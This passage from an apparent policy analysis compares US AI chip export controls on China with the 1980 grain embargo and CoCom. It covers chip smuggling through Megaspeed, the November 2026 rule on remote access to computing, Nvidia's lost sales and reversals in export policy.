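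The main precedent for this kind of cooperation is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan met in Paris to agree on a list of technologies to withhold from the Soviet bloc. Selling a listed item required every member's consent, whereas Carter's grain coalition relied on loose promises.

Restricted technology still got past CoCom's controls. According to Lind and Mastanduno, members granted thousands of exceptions a year in the 1970s, and each American request encouraged others. Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling machines that made its submarines quieter. Toshiba had refused at first, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. Soviet spies stole a great deal more. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions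 had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years a decade later.

Wilse-Samson considers CoCom a success because it held back the Soviet military for decades. Lind and Mastanduno are less sure, because they think the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it wanted and fell behind mainly because it couldn't use it. The West's lead of four to six years was worth having, but it is hard to say how much of it CoCom produced.

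Lind and Mastanduno expect today's coalition to be harder to hold together than CoCom. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. There is also no equivalent committee today, so Washington bargains with one government at a time, which has given Chinese firms time to stockpile between American and allied announcements. A former Biden administration official told them that the Dutch had agreed only "under significant duress".

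If persuasion fails, the United States can use the foreign direct product rule, but a similar attempt in 1982 went badly. That June, Reagan extended American sanctions to European companies using American technology to build equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan backed down in November.

Allied governments have accepted the chip rules so far, largely because their firms need American technology and customers. But that dependence can shrink. After the United States tightened its satellite controls, foreign manufacturers designed American parts out of their products, and the American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005. The premise that other suppliers will not join the ban is therefore false for now, but the allies are reluctant and have reasons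 to loosen their controls later.

### Delay as the aim

Carter wanted to punish the Soviet Union and cut its meat supply. The chip controls are meant to preserve the United States' lead in technology. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the country had previously tried to stay a few years ahead in key technologies but should now keep "as large a lead as possible".

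The grain embargo did little harm once the Soviet Union had replaced half the grain it lost and drawn on its reserves. Chip controls, however, can still work even if China replaces half the chips it loses, provided that American firms keep pulling ahead with more and better chips.

Chip controls can also achieve less than intended while China remains short of chips, if Chinese developers find ways to do nearly as well with fewer. There are signs of this. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model came close to the best American models despite being trained on fewer and weaker chips. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026), Ahmed wrote that Chinese models might soon lag by up to nine months. That is a short delay for a country whose main chip designer makes about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Smuggled chips and rented foreign computing may partly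 explain why the lag isn't longer.

### When the buyer can learn to make the good

The Soviet Union already grew most of its own grain and could not quickly grow much more, so it needed another seller. China can respond to a chip shortage by learning to make chips, and it has more reason to try the longer the shortage lasts.

China is also better placed to learn from foreign technology than the Soviet Union was. Soviet managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods, so the technology their country bought or stole seldom spread. Chinese firms have been much better at adopting foreign know-how, including in solar power and batteries. China now supplies about 80 percent of the world's exported solar cells and about 80 percent of all lithium-ion batteries.

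Catching up in chips will still take years. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to narrow from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But over that period Nvidia's chips will also get more computing power from each gigabyte, and Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations makes the stronger claim that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's numbers, which imply that a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's 2026 output.

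China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls. The government's Made in China 2025 plan had set a target of meeting 70 percent of the country's demand with domestic chips, and by 2019 the state had committed about $48 billion to a national chip fund. The controls increased demand for domestic chips, because Chinese AI labs had little reason to struggle with Huawei's chips when they could buy Nvidia's best.

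According to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), DeepSeek cannot buy the computing it needs, and Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove its chips. DeepSeek's engineers have therefore been writing the software that makes Huawei's chips useful. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

Lost chip customers could be harder to win back than lost grain customers. When Reagan lifted the embargo, Soviet buyers could return to American corn without changing anything on their farms, and they did so for a season. A lab that has rebuilt its software around Huawei's chips would have to redo much of that work to go back to Nvidia.

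## Can chip controls survive diversion, lost sales and changes of policy?

Chip controls could fail even if no other country replaces what the United States withholds. Third parties can divert American chips to China. American companies can lose so much business that the policy becomes hard to defend. The US government can also reverse the policy, as it did when Reagan kept his promise to farmers to end the grain embargo.

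### Smuggled and rented chips

Diversion was a small problem for the grain embargo: the CIA estimated that it amounted to about 3 percent of the withheld grain. It matters more for chips, partly because processors, unlike grain, last for years, so each year's smuggling adds to the stock.

Nobody knows how large that stock is. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were as fast as Nvidia's H100, they would equal about 16 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. At the top of the range, two or three years of smuggling could rival Huawei's annual output. Comparisons that count only Huawei's production therefore understate how much computing power Chinese labs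 have, although older chips lose value as leading labs move to faster ones.

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out computing power. Chris McGuire described its rise in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing partly on New York Times reporting. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, very little for a company that builds data centres. It then won a commitment from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence to ship them, because on paper the customer was Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from other firms.

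Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified about the affair to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He had resigned in November, after his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive came to light, but had since returned to the job. Huang conceded that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China but said the company had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said in his prepared statement that Nvidia had not knowingly sold chips to companies that diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*).

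McGuire thought the hearings' most important purpose was to find out how many chips had gone to China or to Chinese shell companies. Senators repeatedly asked how many Megaspeed had received, and Huang did not give a number. Without that number, we cannot tell whether Megaspeed accounted for a large part of the diversion or was just the part that was discovered.

Chinese firms have also used American chips without importing them, by renting time on computers in other countries. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, describing Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Much of this was legal until November. There is no reliable total for rented computing either, but it is easier to stop than smuggling because the chips stay in a data centre whose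 owner can cut the customer off.

### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, acted against the rental of computing power on 19 November, when its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows the centre will supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' overseas subsidiaries. A data centre already serving such customers has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

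The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of computing speed, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is only about 760 H100s, less than 1 percent of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. Linked data centres count as one, so a Chinese customer cannot stay under the threshold by spreading its work among them. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see.

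The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers likely places for diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export rules. Another part of the rule makes it harder for certain foreign chip designers to have advanced processors made at overseas factories.

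A data centre is much easier to trace than a cargo of grain, and its customers leave records. But the rule still leaves exporters and data centre owners to do much of the work of finding out who is behind each customer. McGuire saw the Megaspeed affair as a warning against relying on private companies for this.

### What the controls have cost Nvidia

Nvidia's most visible loss came in the spring of 2025, when Washington began requiring a licence for the H20, a weakened chip it had designed to satisfy the 2023 rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 stock and supply commitments it no longer expected to use. It also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s and would lose about $8 billion of H20 sales the following quarter. American grain traders could send corn meant for the Soviet Union to Spain or Japan, but few customers outside China wanted the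 H20.

Carter spent heavily to protect grain exporters from the cost of his embargo, whereas Nvidia's shareholders bore the loss on its H20 chip. When the US government later allowed some chip sales to resume, it demanded a share of the proceeds.

Nvidia can sell its standard chips outside China, where demand for them is strong. For the quarter ending 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, slightly more than double that of a year earlier. Licensed sales to China of its Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, brought in $2.4 billion, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2 percent of the total. The company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming it would sell no data centre processors to China.

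The controls may have cost Nvidia money even though its sales elsewhere grew, just as the 1980 embargo may have cost American farmers money despite record grain exports. Nvidia might have grown faster with China open if it could have made the extra chips. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This increase suggests that Nvidia is still trying to secure enough parts and factory time. If supply is the limit, Nvidia can sell the chips it would have sold to China to someone else, and it loses little. The controls will cost it much more if demand elsewhere weakens.

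### Whether lost sales weaken American technology

Huang argues that the controls hurt the United States as well as Nvidia. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that often defends the industry's position, has developed this argument, reasoning that chip companies fund research from sales, so a company that loses a large market will eventually spend less on its next products. Meanwhile, its Chinese rivals gain customers and money for their own research.

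The first half of this argument does not currently apply to Nvidia. In the October quarter, the company returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which include research, so it is not short of money for engineers. The argument may apply better to American makers of chipmaking machines, since they have depended more on Chinese customers.

Supporters of the controls, including analysts at CNAS and the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that Chinese labs are short of computing power now and that selling them chips would relieve the shortage. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so an Nvidia sale now would mostly add to China's computing power and take little business from Huawei. But Huawei's output will grow, and the software that DeepSeek and others are writing for its chips will still be available when it does. Selling Nvidia chips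 today might slow that software work, but would also give Chinese labs better chips in the meantime.

Huang's argument also depends on Nvidia being able to keep the Chinese market if Washington allowed it to, and the last two years give reason to doubt that it could.

### Reversals in Washington and reluctance in Beijing

The H20 ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 the Trump administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand over 15 percent of the revenue from the licensed sales. Chinese regulators then raised security concerns about the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

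In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change formal in January. Officials would now judge each application separately instead of presuming they would refuse it. According to the summary in the Federal Register, exporters had to certify that the United States had enough of the chips, that production for China would not take factory capacity from American customers, and that the buyer had adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips. The government collected a 25 percent tariff by having the chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

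*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Washington had licensed more buyers but that H200 deliveries to China were still negligible. Beijing began admitting limited numbers case by case in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

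Sales of $2.4 billion followed in the October quarter. Even at a low price of $20,000 a chip, that would be 120,000 chips, far below the three million a year in the Council on Foreign Relations' scenario. On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia in Huang's absence, said the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans to resume them. She gave no reason. The announcement came a day after Washington released the new rule on rented computing.

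Unlike Soviet grain purchases after the embargo, Chinese purchases of the H200 stayed small, because Beijing was limiting them. Washington can allow sales again, but it cannot count on winning the market back.

### Whether the reversals make America an unreliable supplier

Chinese companies have had more reason to distrust American suppliers than Soviet grain buyers ever did. A firm that wanted to build on Nvidia's chips lost its supply in April 2025 and again in November 2026. A sensible buyer would stockpile whenever sales were allowed and prepare to do without Nvidia when they weren't.

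The effect of this reputation is even harder to measure for chips than it was for grain. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, so it might have limited imports of the H200 even if American policy had been steady. Morrison Foerster's lawyers describe a policy that has moved "in fits and starts" but has generally tightened since October 2022. A Chinese buyer who expected access to shrink would usually have been right, and even a consistent ban would have given that buyer a reason to look elsewhere.

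Buyers in other countries may be the better test, because Washington wants them to keep using American chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing with different tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but formally repealed it only in November 2026, in the document that also imposed licences on Singapore, Brazil and the other three countries. A data centre company in Malaysia has therefore faced three different policies in under two years. It has few alternatives for now, since Huawei cannot spare chips for export. If that changes, these customers could matter as much to Nvidia as the Soviet market did to American farmers.

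Part of the instability comes from disagreement inside the administration. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, which is very unusual for a Commerce Department regulation. In *Nvidia*, Stuttaford (2026) cited press reports that Commerce had favoured a more lenient approach, and wondered whether Beijing would retaliate by withholding rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. The H200 licences came out of talks with Beijing, so a future president could trade the controls away in a similar deal.

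### The bills in Congress

Congress is trying to make the controls harder to relax. The AI Overwatch Act would write the ban on selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, into law for at least 18 months. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The MATCH Act would stop ASML from selling China any immersion lithography machines, the most advanced DUV models. That would slow Chinese chipmaking, but it would also add to the American pressure that the Dutch government already resented. The Chip Security Act would require a way of checking where exported AI chips are.

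None of the three had become law by 5 December. On 3 December, the day of the hearing, Scott supported a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support improved their chances of getting into the final defence package. McGuire expects Congress to pass both the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act by the end of the year.

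The politics of chip controls are very different from those of the grain embargo in 1981. Farmers were numerous, lived in states that both parties wanted to win, and had a presidential candidate on their side. Nvidia's influence depended heavily on Huang's access to Trump, and the Megaspeed affair has united senators of both parties against the company. Congress responded to the grain embargo by making it harder for a president to stop farm exports, whereas the AI Overwatch Act would make it harder to allow chip exports while the law's ban lasts.
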